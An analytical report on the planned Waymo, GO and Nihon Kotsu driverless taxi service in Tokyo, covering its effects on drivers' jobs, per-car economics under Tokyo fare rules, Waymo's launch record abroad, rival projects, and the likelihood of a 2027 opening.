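Unions have concentrated on ride-sharing too. 東京ハイヤー・タクシー協会's annual report for the year to March 2026 summarises its meetings with them. In June 2025 a group of four labour organisations opposed legalising full ride-sharing and asked for clear criteria for ending the limited scheme. The group also wanted shorter hours and no cuts to pay or conditions when fares rise. The Tokyo branch of another union, 自交総連, wanted the limited scheme ended and government controls on taxi numbers kept. The association's summary doesn't include robotaxis among the main demands, but it is an employers' document and doesn't list everything the unions raised.

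A union that wants ride-sharing to end once taxis are plentiful, because extra cars reduce its members' commission, could easily make the same case against a growing robotaxi fleet. But the partners announced their plan in September 2026, after all of these meetings, so the unions' demands in 2025 are a poor guide to how the unions will respond to it.

Nihon Kotsu says that the service will address future shortages "while coexisting with human-driven taxis". With 100 robotaxis, this is almost certainly true. With a larger fleet, much would depend on how GO's app, which will offer both, divides requests between them. If the app suggested a robotaxi only when no human-driven taxi was close, the robotaxis would mostly carry people who would otherwise have waited or given up. If it offered robotaxis first, they would take trips from drivers even at quiet times. The companies have not announced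 how the app will divide requests.

### The new jobs and who could do them

A driverless service needs people to supervise the cars, go to crashes, and clean and charge the fleet. The number of staff depends mainly on how many cars the authorities let one person supervise. A fleet of 100 cars could need anywhere from three to 34 supervisors on duty at a time. Keeping one post filled day and night takes about five employees, allowing for holidays and sickness, so the fleet could need from 15 to 170 supervisors in total.

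The staffing figures for the rest of the work are rough guesses. If each car needed an hour of cleaning, charging and checks a day, the depot would need about 20 people. Two standby points with two people each would need another 20. In total, the service would employ about 55 to 210 people to do the work of 180 drivers. At the upper end, it would save no labour and so would not ease a shortage of workers.

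Not all of these jobs would be additional, because ordinary taxi companies also employ mechanics and office staff, about one for every five drivers in the national federation's figures. Some of Nihon Kotsu's existing depot staff could look after robotaxis that replaced idle taxis.

Nihon Kotsu's drivers have already taken on a new role in Waymo's test cars. That job will disappear once the cars run without a driver, but the experience should be useful for supervising the cars remotely or recovering them from the street. Drivers also know the roads and are used to dealing with passengers who are ill, lost or drunk.

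Other drivers may find the change less attractive. Taxi driving suits people who want to work past 70 because its pay compares better with other work at older ages. According to the federation, drivers aged 65 to 69 earn an average of 3.79 million yen, slightly more than manufacturing workers of that age, while drivers aged 40 to 59 earn less than their counterparts in manufacturing. An older driver would have to compete for a screen-based job with younger applicants, who might not need a driving licence. Cleaning cars at a depot could be physically harder than driving and pay less.

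### Filling vacancies or replacing drivers

If Tokyo's robotaxi fleet eventually grew to 5,000 cars, then at the rates used above it would make about 89,000 trips a day, a fifth as many as company taxis make now. It would do the work of about 9,000 drivers, equal to 16% of the people who hold a driver's card today.

If the fleet took ten years to reach that size, it would replace the work of about 900 drivers each year, or 1.6% of the current workforce. Companies could probably manage this by hiring fewer people as older drivers left. Passengers would have more cars at busy times, and the remaining drivers might earn about as much as before. If recruitment became difficult again, the robotaxis would fill the vacancies.

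If it took two years, robotaxis would replace the work of 4,500 drivers each year, or 8% of the workforce. The number of registered company drivers in Tokyo fell by no more than about 5% in any year of the pandemic, even though there were far fewer passengers. Drivers would therefore probably leave more slowly than their work disappeared, and those who stayed would share fewer trips. Lower pay would then discourage recruits, which could leave the city short of drivers where and when robotaxis didn't run.

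Waymo plans to quintuple its total fleet by the end of 2027, which suggests that robotaxi numbers can grow much faster than drivers retire, though the partners' plan doesn't include growth that fast. Nihon Kotsu could slow its hiring as robotaxis are added and offer its drivers jobs supervising them. Drivers at Tokyo's 300 or so other taxi companies would face the same competition, but their employers might have no robotaxis for them to supervise.

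## Can the service pay for itself at ordinary taxi fares?

At ordinary Tokyo fares, a robotaxi could make about 11 million yen a year after running costs, or lose about 13 million. The result depends mainly on how busy the cars are and how many staff they need. Even a surplus of 11 million yen per car would cover almost none of Waymo's spending on technology.

### How Tokyo sets taxi fares

The transport ministry sets a range of fares for each of 69 areas, and every taxi company chooses a fare within it. The law still classes central Tokyo as an area with too many taxis, and in such areas companies may not charge less than the minimum in the range.

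When companies with at least half of an area's taxis apply for a change, the ministry sets the fare range so that fares cover typical companies' costs plus a reasonable profit. For central Tokyo, it examined 30 of 306 companies and proposed a rise of 10.14%. The Consumer Commission, which advises the government, accepted the calculation but noted that passengers were facing their second rise since 2022.

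About seven of those ten percentage points are for drivers' pay and conditions. The cabinet ministers responsible for prices approved the rise and promised to monitor whether the money reaches drivers. A robotaxi operator would collect the same higher fare without paying a driver.

The ministry's Kantō bureau published the current tariff, which took effect on 20 April 2026. These are the limits for an ordinary car:

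| | Highest fare | Lowest fare |
|---|---|---|
| First kilometre | 500 yen | 480 yen |
| Distance for each further 100 yen | 232 m | 242 m |
| Time for each further 100 yen, at 10 km/h or less | 85 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Average trip (4.6 km) with no slow traffic | 2,100 yen | 1,980 yen |

Fares are 20% higher between 22:00 and 5:00. The top rate for the "large" class is about 6% more per kilometre, and the partners have not announced which class their cars will be in.

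An app gives a company more freedom to raise prices than to lower them. If the app fixes the fare before the trip, the company can add up to 20%, which would raise the 2,100-yen trip to 2,520 yen. It can also vary the pickup fee with demand. Coupons and discounts for frequent users are legal, but according to 全タク連, a company may not reduce or waive the fare for customers it chooses. Apart from permitted discounts, a robotaxi could therefore undercut the most expensive ordinary taxis by only about 6%.

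According to the introductory summary of 石井's article, fares will stay as they are, but the summary doesn't attribute this to anyone, and Waymo made no such promise. The claim is probably right about the basic fare, because a service under Nihon Kotsu's taxi licence would have to follow the official range. Passengers could still pay more in total. GO says in its annual report that it plans to keep raising its revenue per ride, partly by varying charges with demand.

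### Revenue and costs for one car

The companies have not published a budget, so the account below combines Japanese taxi data with assumptions. It covers one car in a fleet of 100 and leaves out Waymo's spending on software, mapping and validation.

The average taxi fare in the year to March 2026 was 2,478 yen, including 10% consumption tax, according to the Tokyo taxi association's figures. Adding the April fare rise and removing the tax leaves about 2,480 yen, if passengers keep taking the same trips. The low case uses 2,000 yen because a small service area would exclude many long trips.

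Staff costs use the earlier estimates of 55 to 210 people for 100 cars, at an assumed 6 million yen per person. GO's fee is taken as 191 yen, its average revenue per app ride in the quarter to August, as reported in Quartr's *GO (581A) investor relations material* (2026). This probably overstates the cost, since bookings through Waymo's own app might not incur the fee.

| Million yen a year, unless stated | Low case | High case | Basis |
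|---|---|---|---|
| Trips per working day | 18 | 25 | Waymo in the US; Tokyo taxis |
| Working days | 300 | 340 | Assumption |
| Fare without tax (yen) | 2,000 | 2,480 | Assumption; Tokyo average |
| **Revenue** | **10.8** | **21.1** | |
| Car and sensors | 5.0 | 2.0 | Assumed price of 25 or 10 million yen, spread over five years |
| Charging | 0.5 | 0.5 | Assumption |
| Repairs | 1.0 | 0.3 | Assumption |
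| Supervisors | 10.2 | 0.9 | 170 or 15 people per 100 cars |
| Crews on standby | 1.2 | 1.2 | 20 people per 100 cars |
| Cleaning, charging and checks | 1.2 | 1.2 | 20 people per 100 cars |
| Depot space | 1.2 | 0.6 | Assumption |
| Insurance | 1.0 | 0.3 | Assumption |
| GO's fee | 1.0 | 1.6 | 191 yen per trip |
| Administration | 1.5 | 1.5 | Same as an ordinary taxi |
| **Total cost** | **23.8** | **10.1** | |
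| **Result** | **−13.0** | **+11.0** | |

Of all the costs, supervision affects the result most. The low case has one supervisor for every three cars, and the high case has one for every 43. Moving between these ratios changes the result by 9.3 million yen per car, three times as much as the whole difference in the price of the car and its sensors.

Demand matters about as much. A car earning the average Tokyo fare would need about 11 trips per working day to break even with the high case's costs, and 29 with the low case's, which is more than an ordinary Tokyo taxi makes.

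The car could still make money with either of these problems, but not with both. In the high case, it would make 1.7 million yen with 170 supervisors, or 1.3 million yen with the low case's trips and fares.

### Comparison with a human driver

Driver pay is by far the largest cost of an ordinary taxi. In the ministry's forecast for the 30 companies under the new tariff, it takes 72% of fare revenue. That averages about 13.7 million yen a year for each of the companies' 2,797 taxis, shared among two or three drivers. Buying the taxi costs only about 0.3 million yen a year.

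A robotaxi's staff would cost 3.3 million yen in the high case, saving more than 10 million yen. In the low case they would cost 12.6 million yen, saving only about 1.1 million, which is less than the extra cost of even the cheaper robotaxi. Removing the driver would therefore do little to help the service pay for itself if the authorities require one supervisor for every three cars.

Ordinary taxis also make very little money at these fares. In the year to March 2025, the 30 companies kept about 6 yen of every 1,000 they took in. A robotaxi that cost only slightly more to run than a taxi with a driver would lose money.

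### What the Toyota could change

Toyota and Waymo plan to fit the hardware in the plant that builds the bZ4X, which should save the cost of taking finished cars apart in Arizona and shipping them to Tokyo. Toyota can also design the wiring and mountings into the car, and spare parts will be easier to find than for the discontinued Jaguar.

Neither company has published a price for the car. If the price is spread over five years, each million yen off it saves 0.2 million yen per car per year. Cutting the price from 25 million yen to 10 million through factory fitting would save 3 million yen per car per year, but the service still wouldn't make a profit in the low case. The saving also depends on how many cars are built. A hundred cars for Tokyo would hardly justify a production line, but the companies plan to use the same model in Britain and other markets.

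### Why 100 cars may be too few

The main reason to doubt that 100 cars can be profitable is that many costs don't shrink with the fleet. A service that opened with ten cars would still need a supervisor on duty day and night and crews at two standby points. With two people to clean and charge the cars, it would have about 27 employees, at a cost of 16 million yen per car. Drivers for ten ordinary taxis would cost less.

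In the high case, 100 cars would produce a surplus of about 1.1 billion yen a year before any spending on technology. A local team of about 70 engineers and managers, at an assumed 15 million yen each, would use nearly all of it. Waymo also has to keep its maps current, test software on Japanese roads and maintain its safety case for the ministry. Most of this work would cost about the same for 1,000 cars.

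The cars must also be busy from the start. GO could help by offering robotaxis first, but it promises in its annual report not to arbitrarily favour or disadvantage any taxi company when it assigns rides. If Nihon Kotsu is the only company running robotaxis, offering them first could look like favouring it. GO also has reason to be careful because Japan's competition authority published a study of taxi apps in 2025.

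Losses on the first 100 cars may be worth accepting if they lead to lower costs later, though that wouldn't make those cars profitable. If running them shows that one person can safely supervise dozens of cars, the next 1,000 could be much cheaper to run.

### Waymo's prices and losses in America

American prices suggest that many passengers will pay extra for a robotaxi. The price-comparison app Obi collected fares in the San Francisco area in two studies:

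| Average fare | Spring 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 |
| Uber | $15.58 | $17.47 |
| Lyft | $14.44 | $15.47 |

Waymo's premium over Uber fell from 31% to 13% between the two studies. The comparison leaves out tips, which Uber and Lyft drivers often receive but robotaxis don't, so the real gap was smaller. Some passengers also pay for privacy or novelty, and the novelty will fade.

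The 20% limit on app surcharges would allow a similar premium in Tokyo, but tipping is not customary there, so riders would not save a tip to offset the higher fare. The lower limit on fares protects the service from a price war, but it also prevents Waymo from winning customers with very low fares, as ride-hailing companies often did in America.

At the average San Francisco fare, Waymo's half a million weekly trips would bring in about $510 million a year. With 4,000 cars, that is about $128,000 per car, or 19 million yen at an assumed 150 yen to the dollar, which is within the range estimated for Tokyo. The figure may be too high because fares are probably lower in some of Waymo's other cities, or too low because the trip total is a minimum.

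Alphabet doesn't publish a separate profit or loss for Waymo. It reports Waymo within a segment called Other Bets, which lost about $7.5 billion in 2025 on revenue of about $1.5 billion. The loss included a $2.1 billion charge for Waymo employees' pay after Waymo's valuation rose. Waymo is the largest business in the segment, but others contributed to the loss, so the segment's loss is a rough upper limit on Waymo's.

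The $16 billion that Waymo raised in February 2026 would cover about two years of losses on that scale. A surplus of 1.1 billion yen from Tokyo, about $7 million, would offset a thousandth of one year's loss. The first fleet would therefore have little effect on Waymo's finances, whether it made or lost money. Tokyo is more valuable to Waymo as a chance to show that its system works in a dense city with left-hand traffic and a demanding regulator. Success there would help Waymo use Toyota's cars elsewhere and justify a valuation already based on rapid growth.

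### Why GO and Nihon Kotsu might accept losses

GO can afford a modest experiment. According to GO's *(Corrections) Financial Results Presentation of the Year Ending May 2026* (2026), its sales rose 32% to 41.4 billion yen that year and operating profit reached 7.0 billion. Two years earlier it had lost 1.9 billion. Growth has continued, with an operating profit of 3.0 billion yen in the quarter to August.

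GO's listing on the Tokyo Stock Exchange in June 2026 gave it no new money for robotaxis. Its registration document covers only a sale of existing shares, so the proceeds went to the shareholders who sold. GO has 34.6 billion yen in cash, but part of that is fares it has collected and still owes to taxi companies.

GO's share of the cost of the self-driving tests was 754 million yen in the year to May 2026, up from 221 million the year before. At 191 yen per trip, 100 busy robotaxis would bring GO about 160 million yen a year. At that rate, recovering that year's test costs would take more than four years, unless GO negotiates a higher fee for this service.

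GO's preferred profit measure, adjusted EBITDA, leaves out the cost of its self-driving tests. In GO's forecasts for the year to May 2027, adjusted EBITDA is 900 million yen higher than ordinary EBITDA. That difference gives some idea of what GO expects to spend on the tests, though it also covers employees' share-based pay. It was about 1.1 billion yen the year before.

GO kept these forecasts in October, after announcing the Tokyo service. Quartr reports that GO expects the service to have only a minor effect on this year's earnings. Either Waymo is paying most of the early costs, or GO expects its larger bills to come after May.

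GO depends on passengers opening its app first, so its strongest reason to take part is to avoid losing them to a competitor with its own robotaxis. eWeek's *GO's $553M Japan IPO Puts Robotaxi Operations Ahead of Self-Driving Tech* describes a rival plan by Uber, Nissan and the British self-driving company Wayve for a Tokyo pilot that passengers would book through Uber. GO also warns investors that a shortage of taxi drivers could limit its growth. If robotaxis helped GO keep even a few percent of its 115 million annual rides, those rides would be worth more than the fees from the first 100 cars.

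Nihon Kotsu takes more of the operating risk if the division of work reported by 环球网 is right, because it will provide the depots and local staff, whose costs fall most heavily on a small fleet. Waymo could pay Nihon Kotsu a fixed fee, which would shift the risk of empty cars to Waymo. If Nihon Kotsu kept the fares and paid Waymo for the technology, a quiet first year would hurt Nihon Kotsu much more.

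Nihon Kotsu could come to depend less on recruiting drivers, who account for most of a taxi company's costs. Its parent company also held 25.7% of the votes in GO in May 2026, shortly before GO's listing, so the group can benefit if the service makes GO more valuable. If Nihon Kotsu stayed out, another taxi company could become Waymo's operating partner and gain the experience first.

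## How realistic is a start in 2027?

Waymo is slightly more likely than not to offer its first public ride without a driver in Tokyo before the end of 2027, most likely in the last quarter. It has met most of its recent opening dates in the United States, but it is missing the one it set for London, where it needs several official approvals, as it does in Tokyo. It is unlikely to have a fleet of 100 cars in Tokyo by the end of 2027.

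### Waymo's record in American cities

The dates in the table come from Waymo's announcements and press reports at the time. The table starts with the tests that led to each service, so it leaves out Google's much earlier tests in Austin. Some of the dates are accurate only to within a month or two.

| City | First tests | First driverless running | First public driverless riders | Opening date announced beforehand | Months from tests to riders |
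|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | April 2016 | October 2017 | October 2020 | 2018 | 54 |
| Los Angeles | 2022 | early 2023 | October 2023 | none | about 12 |
| Austin | March 2023 | March 2024 | March 2025 | early 2025 | 24 |
| Miami | early 2025 | November 2025 | January 2026 | 2026 | about 12 |
| San Diego | early 2025 | summer 2026 | by September 2026 | 2026 | about 19 |
| San Antonio | May 2025 | around the end of 2025 | February 2026 | 2026 | 9 |
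| Denver | September 2025 | summer 2026 | by September 2026 | 2026 | 12 |
| London | by January 2026 | not yet | not yet | 2026 | – |
| Tokyo | April 2025 | not yet | not yet | 2027 | – |

In the seven American cities, the median time from Waymo's first tests to its first public riders was 12 months. At that pace Tokyo would have opened in April 2026, but its cars still had safety drivers in September. Tokyo would open in April 2027 if it took 24 months, as Austin did, and in October 2029 if it took 54, as Phoenix did. By the end of 2027 Waymo will have had 32 months in Tokyo, longer than it needed in any city in the table except Phoenix, its first. Waymo therefore seems to have enough time for testing.

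The time between Waymo first running cars without a driver in a city and first carrying the public in them helps predict when a service will open. It was three years in Phoenix and one year in Austin, but about three months or less in the four cities that opened in 2026. At its recent pace, Waymo could start running cars without a driver in Tokyo as late as October 2027 and still meet its target. At Austin's pace, it would have to start this month.

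Waymo started driverless service in Phoenix about two years later than it had announced. The service it opened there in December 2018 had safety drivers in the cars. Since then it has met every American date in the table. That record offers only limited reassurance about Tokyo, because Texas and Florida required no special state permit for driverless cars when Waymo prepared its services there. Waymo could therefore open in Austin, San Antonio and Miami largely when it judged itself ready.

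### What happened in London

In October 2025, Waymo (2025) said it intended to offer driverless rides in London in 2026. It gave more detail in January. Road Safety GB's *Waymo aims for September launch for driverless taxis* (2026) reported that a pilot would begin in April and the public service as soon as September. Reuters' *US robotaxi group Waymo aims to launch in London* (2026) gave the target as the fourth quarter.

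Stonham (2026) reported in *Uber and Lyft join Waymo in starting Robotaxi services in London* that Waymo's cars were on London's public roads by early January. On 14 April, Waymo (2026) announced that it had started automated driving there with trained specialists at the wheel. The specialists are still at the wheel, and Waymo says on its London page that it is "not yet offering commercial rides".

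Waymo needs three approvals in London. One national agency must list the vehicle, another must issue a permit for automated passenger services, and Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, must consent. The permit scheme opened only in May 2026. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) found in September that no operator had completed the scheme's first stage. On 21 October TfL reported that no vehicle had been listed and that nobody had asked for its consent, according to FutureSearch's *When will Waymo first offer a paid commercial driverless ride* (2026).

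Local politics has made the timetable in London less certain. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, blames infighting at TfL, technical problems and a power struggle in City Hall. In October the London Assembly's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) examined possible criteria for consent, including road danger, congestion, accessibility and access for emergency services. The assembly urged TfL to refuse consent unless operators met strict conditions, and the mayor, Sadiq Khan, has asked for the power to cap the number of robotaxis. The national government is friendlier to Waymo, and its transport secretary met the company in November to discuss trials.

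FutureSearch, a forecasting company, thinks the first paid driverless ride in London will most plausibly come in early 2028. It assumes that Waymo gets its vehicle listing and permit during the first nine months of 2027, then spends months on driverless tests and employee rides. In an earlier forecast, it gave a median date of February 2028, which would make Waymo more than a year late, and a 10% chance of a date after mid-2029.

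Waymo announced its Tokyo plan 15 months before the end of the target year, about the same lead time as the 14 months for London. But the Tokyo plan has several advantages. Waymo had tested in Tokyo for 17 months when it set the date, whereas it announced its London plan before its cars were on the city's roads. Japan's permit system is three years older than Britain's, and Tokyo's ward mayors cannot veto the service, as TfL can in London. Waymo also has an established local taxi company as a partner.

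Waymo seems to have become more cautious about launch dates abroad. It announced a goal of 2028 for its first riders in Toronto and gave no year for Madrid.

### Honda's plan and the government's targets

Honda, General Motors (GM) and Cruise, GM's self-driving company, had an earlier plan for driverless taxis in Tokyo. In October 2023 they announced a service in the city center for early 2026. They planned to begin with dozens of Cruise Origins, six-seat vehicles with no steering wheel, and expand to 500. Less than three weeks before the announcement, a Cruise car in San Francisco had dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits five days after the announcement.

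GM gave up Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. Dataconomy reported that Honda would reconsider its plan, and Malay Mail, summarizing a Japan Times article, reported that GM's exit left Honda without a firm plan. Honda's plan failed because of events in America, before Japanese officials had to decide whether to approve the service.

The Waymo plan has the same weakness, since GO and Nihon Kotsu can't supply the driving system. Waymo is in a much stronger position than Cruise was, with a large paid service and billions of dollars in new funding, but problems in the United States can still delay the Tokyo launch. In November 2026, Waymo temporarily stopped driverless motorway trips across the United States after a series of incidents (Robinson, 2026, *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways*). The Tokyo service could open without using expressways, so this pause need not change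 the start date. A serious crash on ordinary streets probably would, because Japanese officials would want to know the cause before they approved the same software.

The Japanese government has missed targets too. It wanted driverless transport in limited areas by 2020 but achieved it only on a tiny scale, with the carts in Eiheiji, whose remote staff still counted as drivers at the time. In 2022 it aimed for driverless services in about 50 places by fiscal 2025 and more than 100 by fiscal 2027. Fiscal 2025 ended in March 2026, and only 12 driving permits had been granted by May. That is less than a quarter of the number needed, even if each permit was for a lasting service in a separate place. The newer goal of 10,000 automated vehicles in fiscal 2030 is far more ambitious.

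These failures show that official enthusiasm isn't enough to get services running on time. Most of the local projects were small, so they are a poor guide to what Waymo's cars can do. But the targets give the transport ministry a reason to want a visible success, which could help the Tokyo partners get a quick review.

### The rivals

No rival seems close to running taxis without a driver in Tokyo. The table shows the main plans.

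| Service | Place | How far it has got | Safety driver aboard? | Do passengers pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, GO and Nihon Kotsu | Tokyo | Tests without public passengers; opening planned for 2027 | Yes | No passengers yet |
| Uber, Wayve and Nissan | Tokyo | Pilot due by the end of 2026 | Very likely at first | Unclear |
| Nissan's own service | Yokohama | Public trial finished in January 2026; service planned for fiscal 2027 | Yes | No |
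| Monet Technologies | Tokyo waterfront | Small pilot | Yes | Apparently not |
| Tier IV | Tokyo | Tests; no regular taxi service | Yes | No |

The Uber pilot is the nearest competitor. 财联社's *优步将在东京试点部署Robotaxi 预计2026年底启动* (2026) reported that it uses Nissan Leaf electric cars with Wayve's driving system. Holloway's *Uber taps Hinomaru Kotsu to run Tokyo robotaxi pilot fleet* (2026) reported that the Tokyo taxi company Hinomaru Kotsu will run the depots and charging. The 财联社 article and News On Japan's *Tokyo Plans Self-Driving Ride Trial This Year* (2026) both gave the end of 2026 as the target for starting. As of early December, there seems to be no report that the pilot has started.

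Wayve and Uber have carried paying passengers in London since 3 September, but each car has a licensed driver who remains legally responsible for the trip. Popa explains that the companies avoided the new permit scheme by licensing the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles. With a similar pilot in Tokyo, Uber could carry passengers in self-driving cars before Waymo does, but the pilot would be weak evidence of when Wayve could remove the driver.

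Nissan has a separate project in Yokohama that uses its own technology. From November 2025 to January 2026 it ran five minivans there with safety drivers and recruited about 300 members of the public to ride in them. It plans to offer services in three or four municipalities in fiscal 2027, which ends in March 2028, so they could start in early 2028 and still be on schedule. Monet, a joint venture of SoftBank and Toyota, has run small trials in the Odaiba and Toyosu areas.

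Tier IV, a Japanese company that develops open-source driving software, once had the boldest timetable. In 2023 it planned to start a robotaxi service in Odaiba in 2024 and cover all of Tokyo by 2027. It has since made more progress with buses, including a small one approved for Level 4 on a fixed route in Shiojiri, Nagano Prefecture.

### In what sense it would be Japan's first

In August 2018, Hinomaru Kotsu and the robotics company ZMP carried paying passengers in an automated taxi between Tokyo's Ōtemachi and Roppongi districts. Waymo quotes GO's chairman, Ichiro Kawanabe, as calling the planned service "Japan's first autonomous taxi service" at the March briefing in Tokyo, but that claim is wrong unless qualified. The 2018 taxi followed one fixed route, had a driver at the wheel, and ran for about two weeks. ZMP hoped to remove the driver in time for the 2020 Olympics but didn't.

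Japan already has driverless public transport in Eiheiji. But nobody in the country has yet offered a regular paid taxi service that takes passengers between places of their choice with no driver in the car. Waymo's would be the first if it opens before its rivals and before any separate service using Toyota's cars.

### Would people in Tokyo ride in it?

There is little good evidence on whether Tokyo's taxi passengers would choose a car with no driver. No recent survey seems to have asked a representative sample of them whether they would take one at a given fare and waiting time. Surveys about self-driving cars in general are a weak substitute, since people may dislike the idea and still take a driverless taxi late at night if it is the nearest car.

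The first fleet, however, needs few willing passengers. Company taxis in central Tokyo make about 148,000 booked trips a day. If a fifth of those are in the neighbourhoods that Waymo serves, 100 robotaxis making 1,800 trips a day would need about 6% of the bookings there. An opening fleet of 20 cars would need little more than 1%. At first, people curious to try the service could provide enough demand on their own. In San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, Waymo counted hundreds of thousands of riders within months of opening.

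Public opinion is more likely to affect the start date through officials than through passengers. Ward mayors will hear from residents who don't want the cars on their streets, and a bad crash during the tests could make the public safety commission more cautious even if most passengers were still willing to ride.

### What forecasters expect

Few independent experts have published a view on the Tokyo date. Mai Niizoe, a researcher in Tokyo, thought in January 2026 that the government probably wanted to see Japan's first robotaxis by 2027, according to Malay Mail. Niizoe also said that the main challenge was to build systems that can cope with complex city traffic. The Japan Times article that quoted Niizoe described Japanese companies and officials as cautious, and said that public experiments would have to succeed in 2026 for a city service to exist by 2027. 2026 is nearly over, and Waymo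 has not announced any test in Tokyo without a safety driver.

The main reason to expect a delay is the length of the reviews, which have taken about 11 months in the past, although the transport ministry's target is two. If the partners also need two months of driverless rides before they admit the public, they would have had to apply by the end of November 2026 to complete an 11-month review and open by 31 December 2027. With a two-month review, they could apply as late as the end of August 2027. A six-month review, roughly midway between the two, would require an application by the end of April 2027.

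The partners have not announced an application, though they could have made one without publicity. They also have to prepare for a change in the vehicle rules due at the end of January. In favor of an on-time start, Waymo already runs this kind of service at scale and has been talking to the ministry for some time, so the companies probably had a fair idea of what officials wanted when they chose the date.

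GO forecasts little effect on its earnings before June 2027, which fits an opening in the second half of the year. With an opening that late, a single rejected document or a software fault that needed months of new testing could push the first public ride into 2028.

### Signs of progress to watch for

Several events would show whether the plan is on schedule:

- **A vehicle approval.** This would remove the largest uncertainty, because the other two approvals depend on it. If none has come by the end of September 2027, an opening that year will be very unlikely.
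- **Requests for the ward mayors' opinions.** A ward office could be the first to reveal that the partners have applied for a driving permit and which streets it would cover.
- **A driving permit, followed by trips with an empty driver's seat.** On Waymo's recent American record, public riders could follow within three months.
- **Rides for employees.** These would show that the partners trust the whole operation, including pickups, remote staff and recovery crews.
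- **A published service area and opening hours.** Waymo usually releases a map when it opens, so this would probably come last.

In 2027 the partners could invite the public to ride with a Nihon Kotsu driver at the wheel, as Waymo did in Phoenix in 2018 and Wayve does in London now. This would not be the driverless service they have promised, though the press might report it as Tokyo's first robotaxis.
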